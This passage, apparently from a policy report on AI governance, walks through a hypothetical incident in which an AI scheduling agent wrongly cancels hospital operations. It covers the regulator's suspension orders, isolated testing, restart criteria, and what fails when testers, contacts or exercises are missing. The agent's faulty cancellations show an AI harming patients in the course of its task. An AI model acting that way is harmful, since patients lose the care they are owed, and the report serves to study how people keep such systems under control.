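| Six months | Regulator, after an independent review | Make the approval rule permanent, change it or drop it | New incidents that the rule does not cover | The review finds that it costs more than it saves |

On the first day, officials act without knowing the cause. They use the register to find which hospitals have the agent, and the American contact point reaches the developer's duty staff, where it is still Sunday night. The developer reports what it knows within 24 hours and copies its logs for the investigator. The duty officer's order covers one product, so a mistaken order would do limited damage.

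By the third day, testers have built a mock hospital on an isolated network. They see the fault in 6 of 200 runs with the local company's software and in none of 200 runs without it. If the model alone caused the fault 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no faults in 200 runs would be about 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). The head of the regulator therefore renews the agent's suspension but leaves the model available to everyone else. The local company can challenge the order before a judge, who sees the same test results.

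Suppose the company has a repair ready by the twentieth day, and it passes 3,000 test runs, each representing one day in one hospital. This gives about 95% confidence that the fault now occurs in fewer than 0.1% of hospital-days. At a rate of 0.1%, 40 hospitals would still see a failure about every 25 days, so the restart criteria also require hospitals to reconnect gradually. Five reconnect first, with a circuit breaker and staff who approve each cancellation, and the others follow over the next month if nothing goes wrong.

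The investigator publishes a preliminary report by day 30, and the regulator completes its draft rule on agents in essential services. Testers have not found the fault in any other developer's model, so the minister does not order a pause. At six months, reviewers compare the staff time spent on the approval rule with the faulty cancellations it has caught.

### The same incident with one element missing

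Without testers, the timetable fails on the third day. The local company and the developer blame each other. The head of the regulator cannot tell who is right and suspends the whole model to be safe, cutting off thousands of customers who never used the agent. A week later, the developer's lawyers ask why a scheduling fault in some hospitals justifies suspending the model for every user. Like the Interior Department in *Hornbeck*, the regulator cannot justify so broad an order, and the judge cancels it. By then the 72-hour suspension of the agent has lapsed, so hospitals can reconnect it with the fault still there.

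In a scenario without restart criteria, the first two weeks go well. The repair passes its tests on the twentieth day, but a patients' group objects and the minister asks for a second review. When that review finds nothing, officials ask for a guarantee that nobody can give for any model. If working from saved schedules delays five operations a day in each hospital, it would delay about 36,000 operations over six months.

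Without the contact abroad, British officials lose hours at the start. They leave messages at the developer's sales office, which opens at 8 a.m. in California, or 4 p.m. in Britain. By then the hospitals have disconnected the agent, but other customers are still using it, and the developer may have deleted some of its short-term logs.

Failing to hold an exercise causes harm even earlier. At 9 a.m., the duty officer has the legal power to suspend the agent but has never used it, and nobody has made clear whether a minister must agree first. The officer waits for a meeting at noon, and in those three hours the agent reaches the other 28 hospitals.
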